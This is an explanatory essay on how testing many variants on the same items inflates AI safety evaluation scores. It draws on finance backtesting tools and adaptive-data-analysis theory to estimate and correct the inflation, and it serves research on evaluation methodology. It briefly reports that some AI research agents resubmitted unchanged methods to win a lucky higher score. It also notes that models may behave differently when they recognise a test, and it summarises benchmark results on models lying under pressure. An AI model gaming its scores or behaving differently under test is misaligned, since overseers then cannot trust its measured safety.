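# How repeated testing inflates measured progress in AI safety, and which finance tools can correct it

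## Safety evaluations, backtests and the problem they share

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model shows a wanted or unwanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or lying under pressure. Researchers also use these tests to decide which attempted improvements to a model to keep. When a team tries many versions of a safety method on the same test and reports the best score, that score tends to overstate how good the version is.

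Quantitative finance, in which investors trade by explicit computer rules, has the same problem. Investors choose these rules by testing them on past prices, and rules that do very well in the tests often do worse than expected with real money. Finance researchers have built tools to estimate how much of a good result comes from trying many rules and picking the best, and safety researchers can adapt many of these tools to their own evaluations.

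### Two evaluations

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed the deception test in *The MASK Benchmark* to separate lying from being wrong. A benchmark is an evaluation that many groups share. In the sense that MASK measures, a model is lying if it gives one figure when someone asks plainly and a different one when the situation rewards a different one, but it is only mistaken if it has a figure wrong and repeats it.

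An item is one prompt, question or scenario in an evaluation. Each MASK item centres on a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The evaluators send the model a human-written "pressure prompt", in which a false answer would serve some goal. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral words, and for yes/no propositions they add two indirect questions to check that the answer is stable. A second language model, acting as judge, identifies what each reply asserts, and a program compares the results. A reply under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's stable neutral answer. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do replies from a model with no stable answer. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

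Among the ten models in the paper's headline comparison, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These rates are not comparable with the newer ones in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which uses a regraded dataset derived from MASK where obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. On that dataset, the dishonesty rates are 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests models against jailbreaks, prompts crafted to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It covers 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to chemical weapons. An automated attack turns each behaviour into prompts, the model replies, and a classifier decides whether the reply carries out the behaviour or clearly tries to. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that succeed, so lower is safer. This rate depends heavily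 on the attack. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page presents results for 81 models on 400 of the behaviours, sent directly, without an attack, and lists that version of the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

Scores like these can decide whether a company releases a model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK for deployment, a condition that xAI's own Grok 2 would have failed. The corresponding passage in the 2026 version no longer includes this criterion and describes benchmarks for loss of control only in general terms.

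### The development loop

Suppose a team wants its model to lie less. The team proposes a variant, a version of a safety method with its own training data, training objective and settings. It trains the model with that variant and scores the result. If the score beats the best so far, the team keeps the variant and builds on it; otherwise it discards the variant and tries another. When time or money runs out, the team reports the variant with the best score.

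A trial is one scoring of one variant, whether or not anyone reports it. The selection set consists of the items whose scores decide which variant is kept. A held-out set consists of items that were not used to build or choose the variant.

Even when researchers compare only two methods, the winner can depend on the test conditions. Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making models more honest. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% on Llama-2-7B and 8.8% on the larger Llama-2-13B. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. A team that tested only the smaller model would have reported the instruction as the better method, even though the other method did better on the larger model.

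Repeated use of one benchmark is normal, and benchmark developers expect it. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench so that attacks and defences could develop together, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls it "especially valuable for iterative safety training". Mazeika and colleagues also warned that such metrics face "considerable optimization pressure". They set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final test, and forbade tuning on the 410. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 MASK items and kept another 500 private to track overfitting. The public leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page uses the private items. Such splits protect a result only while the team doesn't use the held-out scores to make decisions. If a team chooses between two variants by those scores, the held-out items become part of its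 selection set.

AI agents can also run the loop very quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents run it with parts of MASK and HarmBench among the selection sets. The best scores were selected from roughly 150 scored methods, on benchmarks of around 200 items each.

In a running example based on those numbers, a hypothetical team tries 150 variants and scores each of them once on the same 200 pass/fail items. Its baseline, the model before any of this work, has a true pass rate of 80%, meaning it would pass 80% of an endless supply of new items of the same kind.

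### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a researcher who hopes to profit from momentum, the tendency of rising prices to keep rising. A common rule compares a short-run average of recent prices with a long-run average and trades when the two cross. Even this simple rule has at least five settings: the two averaging lengths, the thresholds for buying and selling, and the loss at which to exit the trade. Across thousands of securities, there are billions of possible combinations, and the researcher can try each one on the same finite stretch of history.

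Researchers usually compare strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) calls the dominant metric for evaluating investment skill. It is a strategy's average excess return (what it earned beyond a risk-free investment) divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If two strategies both average an excess return of 1% a month, but the standard deviation of monthly returns is 2% for one and 10% for the other, their monthly Sharpe ratios are 0.5 and 0.1. The steadier strategy gives much better evidence that its profit is real.

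Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, make the link to evidence exact:

*t* = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Here *T* is the number of return observations, and *t* is the number of standard errors by which the average return differs from zero. The Sharpe ratio and *T* must use the same time unit. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 sustained for twenty years gives a *t* of 0.75 × √20, or about 3.35. In a single test, a strategy with no true profit would produce a result that extreme about 8 times in 10,000. Harvey and Liu stress that this calculation makes sense for a researcher who starts from an economic theory and tests it directly, but greatly overstates the evidence when someone has explored hundreds of strategies and presents the most profitable.

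The correspondence with safety research is close:

| In finance | In safety research |
|---|---|
| Trading strategy | Variant |
| One return observation, such as one month's return | One item |
| Backtest | Evaluation |
| Live trading | Deployment |

The identity also holds for evaluations. In the running example, each item counts as a return measured against the 80% baseline, so a pass earns 0.2 and a fail loses 0.8. A variant that passes 172 of the 200 items (86%) then has an average return of 0.06 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The ratio of the two is about 0.17, and multiplying it by √200 gives a *t* of about 2.4. If the team had tried only one variant, that would be respectable evidence of an improvement. It is much weaker evidence when the variant is the best of 150, because the highest score that luck alone can produce rises with the number of trials.

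The two fields differ in what they can check. A safety team can write new test items, but nobody can produce a second copy of the last twenty years of market history. Investors can, however, count the profit or loss from live trading, while nobody scores most of what a deployed model does. xAI notes in its 2025 framework that outside reports can reveal only a limited amount because most AI use is private.

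### Three ways a reported gain can mislead

If everyone in a large office predicts ten football results and the office then gives its betting money to whoever got the most right, somebody has to come top. The winner may know a little about football, but part of the winning score was luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck next week. This is the winner's curse, the upward bias in the measured score of whichever candidate scored best. Harvey and Liu take the term from medicine, where discoveries made in small studies tend to exaggerate the effect. The bias doesn't require learning or feedback. The team in the running example could write all 150 variants before seeing a single score, and the best score would still be biased upward. Bailey and colleagues describe an online demonstration from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that generates random returns and then searches for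 the best days of the month to hold the imaginary asset. After a few hundred iterations it finds highly profitable strategies, which fail on new data.

Adaptive reuse means designing new variants in the light of earlier scores on the same items, then testing on those items again. The development loop always does this, because each proposal starts from whatever scored well before. Information about those particular items gradually gets into the variants, even if nobody ever trains on them. Similarly, a student who sits the same practice exam every evening and learns only her total mark can change a few answers each time and keep the changes that raise it. After a month her mark is high, but she may have learned very little chemistry. Information about the test can also come from what researchers already know. Bailey and colleagues point out that any seasoned researcher knows roughly how markets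 moved during a supposedly held-out period, and may use that knowledge in designing a strategy, "consciously or not".

Inflation is a variant's score on the selection set minus its true score on fresh items of the same kind. Luck and adaptive reuse both cause it, so a new batch of items, used once, will reveal inflation from either source, as precisely as the batch's size allows.

Fresh items do not help with the proxy gap, which is the difference between improving on fresh items of a test and improving the behaviour that the test stands for. For example, a learner driver might practise the manoeuvres that examiners ask for until he can do them on any street in town. He would pass with any examiner on any day, so his result is not due to luck or to memory of one route, but he may still be dangerous on a motorway at night.

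Evasive replies and unstable answers can lower a model's lie rate on MASK because they don't count as lies. In the full results from Ren and colleagues, the very small Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lie rate, 13.1%, but it was honest on only 13.9% of items. On the rest, it mostly evaded the question or had no consistent answer to contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied twice as often but was honest on 47.6% of items. A variant of a model could therefore achieve a lower lie rate on any number of new MASK items just by being vaguer.

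*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a risk management framework with the same MASK criterion, makes the broader objection that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". Correcting for the number of trials could not settle this dispute, because it is about what the test represents. xAI acknowledges part of the problem in its 2025 framework, which says that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test environment.

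Even if a team runs every trial properly and honestly reports the best score, readers will overrate it if they don't know how many trials the team ran. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) makes this complaint about finance, where analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors can't judge how much luck contributed to the performance of the one they are offered.

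An inflated score can still reflect real improvement. If the winner in the running example scored 90% and its true pass rate were 85%, half of the ten-point gain would be real. Chen and colleagues describe their best-of-150 score as "biased upwards", but on all ten of the behaviours they studied, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had not used in the search.

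## How choosing the best of many scores inflates the result

The winner's curse inflates the best score by an amount that depends on the noise in each score, the number of variants, and how much the variants really differ.

### The noise in one score

Part of the noise comes from which questions the test contains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5.

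The answers vary too, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, under different randomness settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) across the 20 tries. The effect can be large on short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics test varied by up to 15 points between runs of the same model.

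The judge that scores the replies also introduces error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified labels of replies to adversarial prompts and found them on average only slightly better than a coin flip. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two widely used judges, including HarmBench's, and found substantial disagreements that depended on the model and the attack. Some judging errors are random, but others are consistent. A judge that always labels vague replies as refusals will do the same on new items, so that error belongs to the proxy gap and adding items won't remove it.

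Finally, a model's score depends partly on the training seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained the same small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the seed, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% for one seed and 82% for another, though randomness in the answers contributed to that gap. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem on a 1,000-item capability test, where the sampling of items implied an error of ±3.4 points and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

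Whether a good seed counts as luck depends on whether the team keeps the trained model or only the method. A model trained with a good seed is better and will stay better on fresh items, so a team that deploys it keeps the benefit. The benefit of that seed disappears when the team applies the method to another model, as safety researchers often want to do.

Some of the AI agents that Chen and colleagues studied exploited scoring noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score.

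For pass/fail items, the size of the noise from items and answers is easy to work out. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let *p* be the true pass rate. A pass lies 1 − *p* above the average and happens with probability *p*. A fail lies *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − *p*. The variance of one result is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root:

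standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In the running example, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Roughly a third of such scores will miss the true rate by more than that. When the model answers each item once, the formula accounts for both the draw of items and the randomness in the model's answers because, as Wang explains, the two variances add up to the total. It doesn't account for variation from the training seed or a judge's consistent mistakes.

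### The best of 150 equal variants

If none of the 150 variants has any effect, each has a true pass rate of 80%, but their scores will still vary around 80%.

The usual estimate of how high the top score will be comes from finance. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, adjust a trading strategy's result for the number of strategies tried. The approximation behind that adjustment, which the tutorial *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) explains, assumes many independent trials with normally distributed errors:

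E[max] ≈ σ[(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

- E[max] is the expected amount by which the best score exceeds the true rate that all the variants share.
- σ is the standard error of each score, here 2.8 points.
- *N* is the number of variants, here 150.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a height on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96, because 97.5% of draws fall below 1.96.
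- γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718.

For 150 variants, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/150) is about 2.48, the value that one draw in 150 exceeds on average. The best of 150 draws is often close to this value but sometimes much higher, which raises its average. The other term, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(150e)), accounts for this. It is about 2.81, the value that one draw in 408 exceeds on average. Weighting the two values by 0.423 and 0.577 gives 2.67 standard errors. Each standard error is 2.83 points, so the total is about 7.6 points, and the best of 150 useless variants would score 87.6% on average.

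The 86% score from earlier, as the best of 150 with independent errors, is therefore slightly worse than luck alone would produce on average.

The same formula shows how the inflation changes with the number of variants and items:

| Variants tried, all truly at 80% | 100 items | 200 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 points | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 150 | 10.7 points | 7.6 points | 3.8 points |
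| 1,500 | 13.5 points | 9.5 points | 4.8 points |

Going from 150 variants to 1,500 adds only about two points of inflation on a 200-item test. The first few dozen trials cause most of the inflation, so even a team that tried ten variants has a meaningfully inflated score. Quadrupling the number of items halves the inflation.

These figures are too high if the variants' errors are correlated, which they usually are when every variant is tested on the same items. If the 200 items happen to be easy, all 150 scores rise together. Only the part of the error that differs between variants affects which one wins. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of that part is σ√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it is half of σ, so the winning score is on average about 3.8 points too high instead of 7.6. An 86% score would then be above the 83.8% that luck would give on average, but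 with uncorrelated errors it would be below the average of 87.6%. Papers rarely report this correlation.

A team can estimate the correlation from its own item-by-item results. Wang compared many pairs of language models on shared questions and found a rough rule that, on many evaluations, the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score. If the errors were independent, the difference would have twice that variance, so the rule implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, the winning score in the running example would be about 5.3 points too high.

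The correlation can also be much higher. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own software for finding the best prediction model for a table of data. It scored dozens of candidates on the same test rows and reported the best result. The measured inflation was only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of what a standard bound for independent errors suggested, because the candidates shared most of their noise. Variants trained separately with different seeds probably share less of their noise, but nobody should assume a value for the correlation without checking.

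Readers can't tell how much selection took place by looking at the winning prompt. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) presents two ordinary-looking prompts for the same ten planning tasks, one reworded until the model solved 80% of them and the other until it solved 30%. The more successful prompt is the odder one, which tells the model to imagine it is narrating a story. With ten tasks, the standard error of each score is above 12 percentage points, so part of the gap may also be luck.

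### When some variants really are better

A team usually hopes that its variants differ. Suppose their true pass rates still average 80% but have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that their scoring errors are independent. The variance of the scores is now 4² from real differences plus 2.83² from noise, or 16 + 8 = 24, so their standard deviation is √24, about 4.9 points. Multiplying this by 2.67 puts the expected top score about 13 points above the average, at 93%.

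Real differences between variants account for 16 of the 24 units of variance, so on average two-thirds of any variant's lead over the mean is real. For the winner, about 8.7 points of the lead are real and the other 4.4 are luck. The inflation is smaller than when all the variants are equally good, because a better variant needs less luck to come top.

Shrinkage is the correction that follows from this. It pulls each score towards the average of all the variants:

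estimated true rate = average + [true variance / (true variance + error variance)] × (score − average)

In this case a score of 93% becomes 80 + (2/3 × 13), or about 88.7%. If the variants were all equally good, the true variance would be zero and the formula would adjust every score to 80%. It would barely change the scores if the test were extremely long, because the error variance would be close to zero.

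The team can estimate the variance of the true effects by taking the variance of its 150 scores, here about 24, and subtracting the 8 that the standard error predicts. Animal breeders use the same shrinkage formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. The variance estimate is poor when there are few variants. The formula also assumes that true effects are roughly normally distributed, so it would shrink one real breakthrough among 149 ineffective variants far too much.

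The winner's curse inflates top scores on public leaderboards, where the candidates are finished models from many developers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks of capability and response quality. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 points, on a test with 988 tasks, to 3.86 points, on one with 50 tasks and many systems scoring near the top. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 records set on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

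Xu and colleagues also tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, choosing the leader on one half, and scoring that leader again on the other. The average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove this bias, because ranking noisy scores is enough to produce it.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

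A safety team generates its own candidates and builds on the winners, so its situation is closer to the one in Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The tasks in that paper measured capability, not safety. Models from the Qwen family sorted questions into 50 answer types (the TREC dataset), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77), and solved grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). The loops changed the models' written instructions but not their weights, and a fixed program marked the answers, so neither a training seed nor a judge model added noise.

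Each run started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it had got wrong, and wrote up to four new versions of the instruction. The program scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same throughout the run. The best new version replaced the current instruction only if it scored higher. Hu and Tang kept another 600 items out of the loop to measure real progress.

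Some exploratory runs scored every rewrite on the held-out items, including the rejected ones. Most rewrites lowered the score. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

This makes a keep-if-better rule more misleading, because the rule accepts a harmful rewrite only when random error makes it look better. Suppose a rewrite is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard error. The error in its score averages zero over all possible scorings, but in the scorings where the loop accepts it, the score is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. The log would then show an average improvement of about half a standard error, even though the instruction had got worse by one standard error.

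Hu and Tang used the held-out items to check the shrinkage formula. They picked the best rewrite in each generation using a small part of those items, then measured its lead over the generation's average on the rest. When they chose using 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead remained on the other items, depending on the setting. The formula predicted the remaining share to within about 6 percentage points on average, and about 3 when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of effects. Their version of the formula includes only the noise that differs between candidates, for the same reason that correlated errors matter less in the running example.

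They then ran a confirmatory study, with the hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs for each combination of model, task and selection-set size. The averages for simple keep-if-better loops were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Inflation, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (1.5B), TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
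| Larger model (7B), TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Small model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Small model, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the 16-item loops improved by an average of 12.5 points on their own selection sets, while their real accuracy fell slightly.

The inflation grew as the loop reused the same items, so luck in a single choice doesn't explain all of it. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 in the last ten, measured relative to the starting instruction's own offset. The study can't cleanly separate this effect, called adaptive reuse, from the winner's curse.

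A newer model that started from a competent instruction had the same problem. Over eight runs on TREC with 16 items, its selection-set score rose by 14.8 points on average, while its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. That fall was too small to distinguish from zero. With 256 items, the selection-set score rose by 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

I expect safety work to be noisier than this, because sampled answers, judges and training seeds all add errors that Hu and Tang's set-up mostly avoided.

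### A more accurate number and a better choice

If a team subtracts 7.6 points from all 150 scores, or shrinks them all by the same factor, the same variant still comes top. Either correction makes the reported score more believable, but neither helps the team choose a better variant.

Hu and Tang tried to improve how rewrites are chosen by using stricter rules than keeping any rewrite that scores better. Under one rule, they accepted a rewrite only if it beat the current instruction by a statistically significant margin. Under another, they used a pilot study to estimate how good rewrites usually are, shrank the measured gains accordingly, and accepted the best rewrite only if its estimated gain was still positive. Under a third, they chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

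Stricter rules helped with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points. The pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better than that, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. But over whole runs, none of the rules reliably beat keep-if-better. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points below it on average and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant.

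The significance test shows the trade-off most clearly. In the small model's eight TREC runs with 16 items, it accepted two rewrites in total, while keep-if-better accepted 22. Inflation fell from 17.3 points to 5.9, but the real gain also fell, from 13.7 points to 6.3, so the team would have ended up with a worse instruction.

A small validation set can also inflate the score without leading to a worse prompt. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, on TREC with equal search budgets. With 16 validation items, its scores showed a gain of 38.8 points when the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, they showed a gain of 15.9 when the real gain was 18.9. The small set did as well partly because scoring each candidate on fewer items let GEPA try many more candidates. Another optimiser, MIPROv2, chose from nearly the same proposals with either set, and the larger set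 raised its real gain from 5.8 points to 11.4.

A team needs a less noisy comparison to choose better among a fixed group of variants. In the running example with real differences and independent errors, the true performance of the best of the 150 variants is about 10.7 points above the average, but that of the variant that scores highest on 200 items is only 8.7 points above it. Testing on 800 items would raise the winner's true advantage to about 10.1 points and reduce the inflation in its score from 4.4 points to 1.3.

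Having models answer each question several times can also help. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging over answers doesn't reduce the luck in which questions the test contains, and it doesn't replace retraining a promising variant with other seeds.

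A team that only wants an unbiased estimate of its gain can get one with few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and scoring on the 64 unused items removed that bias. The typical error of a single estimate (the root-mean-square error) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinkage needed no extra evaluations and removed most of the average bias, but its typical error was 10.7 points.

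An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain in those runs was 6.2 points. With 64 unused items, a team can detect a false gain of 15 points, but it can't tell whether a particular run really gained three. Hu and Tang estimate that this would take a few hundred unused items.

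## What happens when each attempt learns from earlier scores

The estimate for the best of 150 variants assumes that the team could have written all 150 before seeing any scores. In a development loop, the team bases variant 40 on how the first 39 scored on the same 200 items. With a different 200 items, the team would have seen different scores and built a different variant 40.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from the winner's curse and from the risk that, over many tests, a useless change eventually passes one by luck. Both would happen even with fresh items in every round, and standard statistical corrections deal with them by counting the tests. Those corrections assume that each candidate is independent of the items used to score it. That assumption fails when a team reuses items, because later candidates depend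 on them.

Suppose a team chooses each new variant based on which earlier ones beat the best score so far. Ten such yes/no results can form 1,024 different sequences, and each could lead to a different eleventh variant. The log shows only the eleventh variant the team tried, but the test items helped determine which one that was, so a correction based on eleven trials is too small.

### Climbing a test that contains no signal

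*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to get a high score without learning anything. Blum and Hardt were thinking of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions where entrants repeatedly submit answers and see their scores.

An analyst could score about 69% on a test of 200 true-or-false questions without seeing the questions or the answers, by using the scores of earlier attempts. The analyst first submits 150 sheets of random answers, which score 50% on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Slightly under half of the sheets score above 50%, and these average about 53%. The analyst keeps only these sheets, about 70 of them, and submits their majority answer to each question. Each sheet is only slightly better than chance on these questions, but the small advantages add up across the sheets while much of the randomness cancels out. On new questions, the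 majority answer would be right half the time.

| Random sheets scored | Best single sheet | Majority vote of sheets above 50% | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 59% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 62% | 94% | 50% |

Only the final sheet used the earlier scores. A correction that assumes 151 independent trials would put the best score expected from luck at about 59%, so a score of 69% would look like strong evidence of real knowledge.

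The vote also gains far more from extra trials than the best single sheet does. With *k* trials and *n* questions, its inflation initially grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), while the best single sheet's grows roughly with √((log *k*)/*n*). Blum and Hardt simulated the method with 4,000 scored answers and another 8,000 that never affected the scores. The combined sheet kept improving on the 4,000 but stayed at chance on the 8,000. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places didn't prevent this, because the method works even when the reported scores are off by more than a percentage point.

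An analyst can make this mistake without trying to cheat. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who checks whether each of many measurements is positive or negative on average, then uses those signs to combine them all into one model. Even on pure noise, the model appears to have found a pattern, and the pattern looks stronger with more measurements. A safety team might do something similar by trying 150 small changes to its training data and merging all those that scored above the baseline. Whether the lucky gains would add up in the same way depends on how far the merged model keeps each change's effects on individual test items.

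### The worst case

Dwork and colleagues asked how many averages, such as the pass rate of one variant, a researcher can estimate accurately from one sample of *n* items. If the researcher chooses all the averages in advance, the number can grow exponentially with *n*. If the researcher may choose later averages based on earlier results, and estimates each one with the ordinary sample average, the number can grow only in proportion to *n*. The textbook remedy is to test each variant on fresh items, but a team with 150 variants and 200 items per test would then need 30,000 items.

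Adding random noise to the answers helps because it hides details of the particular sample. Dwork and colleagues proved that a practical method of this kind can accurately answer roughly *n*² adaptive questions from a sample of size *n*. They also found a method that can answer exponentially many, but it needs an impractical amount of computation.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about *n*³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about *n*², which nearly matches what the noisy method achieves.

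Hardt and Ullman's proof constructs an analyst who works out which items are in a sample of *n* items. The analyst's questions use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers developed for watermarking digital content. Any accurate set of answers to about *n*² of these questions reveals one item. The analyst then excludes that item and repeats the process. After identifying nearly the whole sample, the analyst can easily ask a question for which the sample gives an inaccurate answer.

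These theorems describe how the limits grow with *n*, so they don't give the number of variants that a 200-item test can support. They also cover every possible analyst, including one who is trying to break the test. A researcher who changes a learning rate because the last change seemed to help learns much less about the individual items than that analyst would.

### What happened on heavily reused tests

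Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and found little overfitting, in which models fit the particular test items and do worse on new ones. Scores on the reused items were, if anything, slightly worse than scores on the items held back until the end. Dwork and colleagues, by contrast, cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing a test leads to overfitting.

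Larger studies followed in 2019. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, collecting 10,000 new images for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, which has ten. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test than on the old one, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. The model that did best on the old ImageNet test scored 82.9% on it and 72.2% on the new one.

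Later models lost fewer points on the new test than earlier ones did. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while a method from before deep learning lost 12.5. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, later models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

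Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the old ones. When they used only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. This difference in difficulty prevented the study from measuring inflation directly.

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits the test items at random, shows entrants their scores on the public part during the competition, and uses the private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of adaptive overfitting. Among the highest-scoring submissions, any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

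Most of the exceptions had either a split that wasn't truly random or a very small test. Three of them had public sets of 90, 209 and 400 items. Small tests give noisy scores even without adaptive reuse, so these cases don't isolate its effect. Some small tests were not exceptions, including a CIFAR-10 competition with 300 public items and 1,634 submissions, although that comparison used the average over all submissions, which can hide inflation in the winner's score. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

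### Strategies that fit into a few words

One possible explanation is that researchers have little opportunity to use what they learn about individual items. Blum and Hardt suggested that a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learns very little from the test. Others have pointed out that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so a team that tries hundreds of them has tried fewer distinct models than it seems.

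Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the related idea that successful strategies are simple enough to describe very briefly. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but often ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. A list like that can contain little information about particular test items.

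Researchers can test this with AI agents because a new agent starts with no memory of an earlier agent's work. Bertran and colleagues ran agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight datasets. The tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences, classifying CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, generating images, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and modelling text.

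On each of eight datasets, an exploring agent edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on a selection set. It kept changes that improved the score and reverted the others, for up to several hundred rounds. The selection sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, or 5 million tokens (words and word fragments) for the text task. On all eight datasets, scores on the selection set stayed close to scores on an unseen held-out set throughout.

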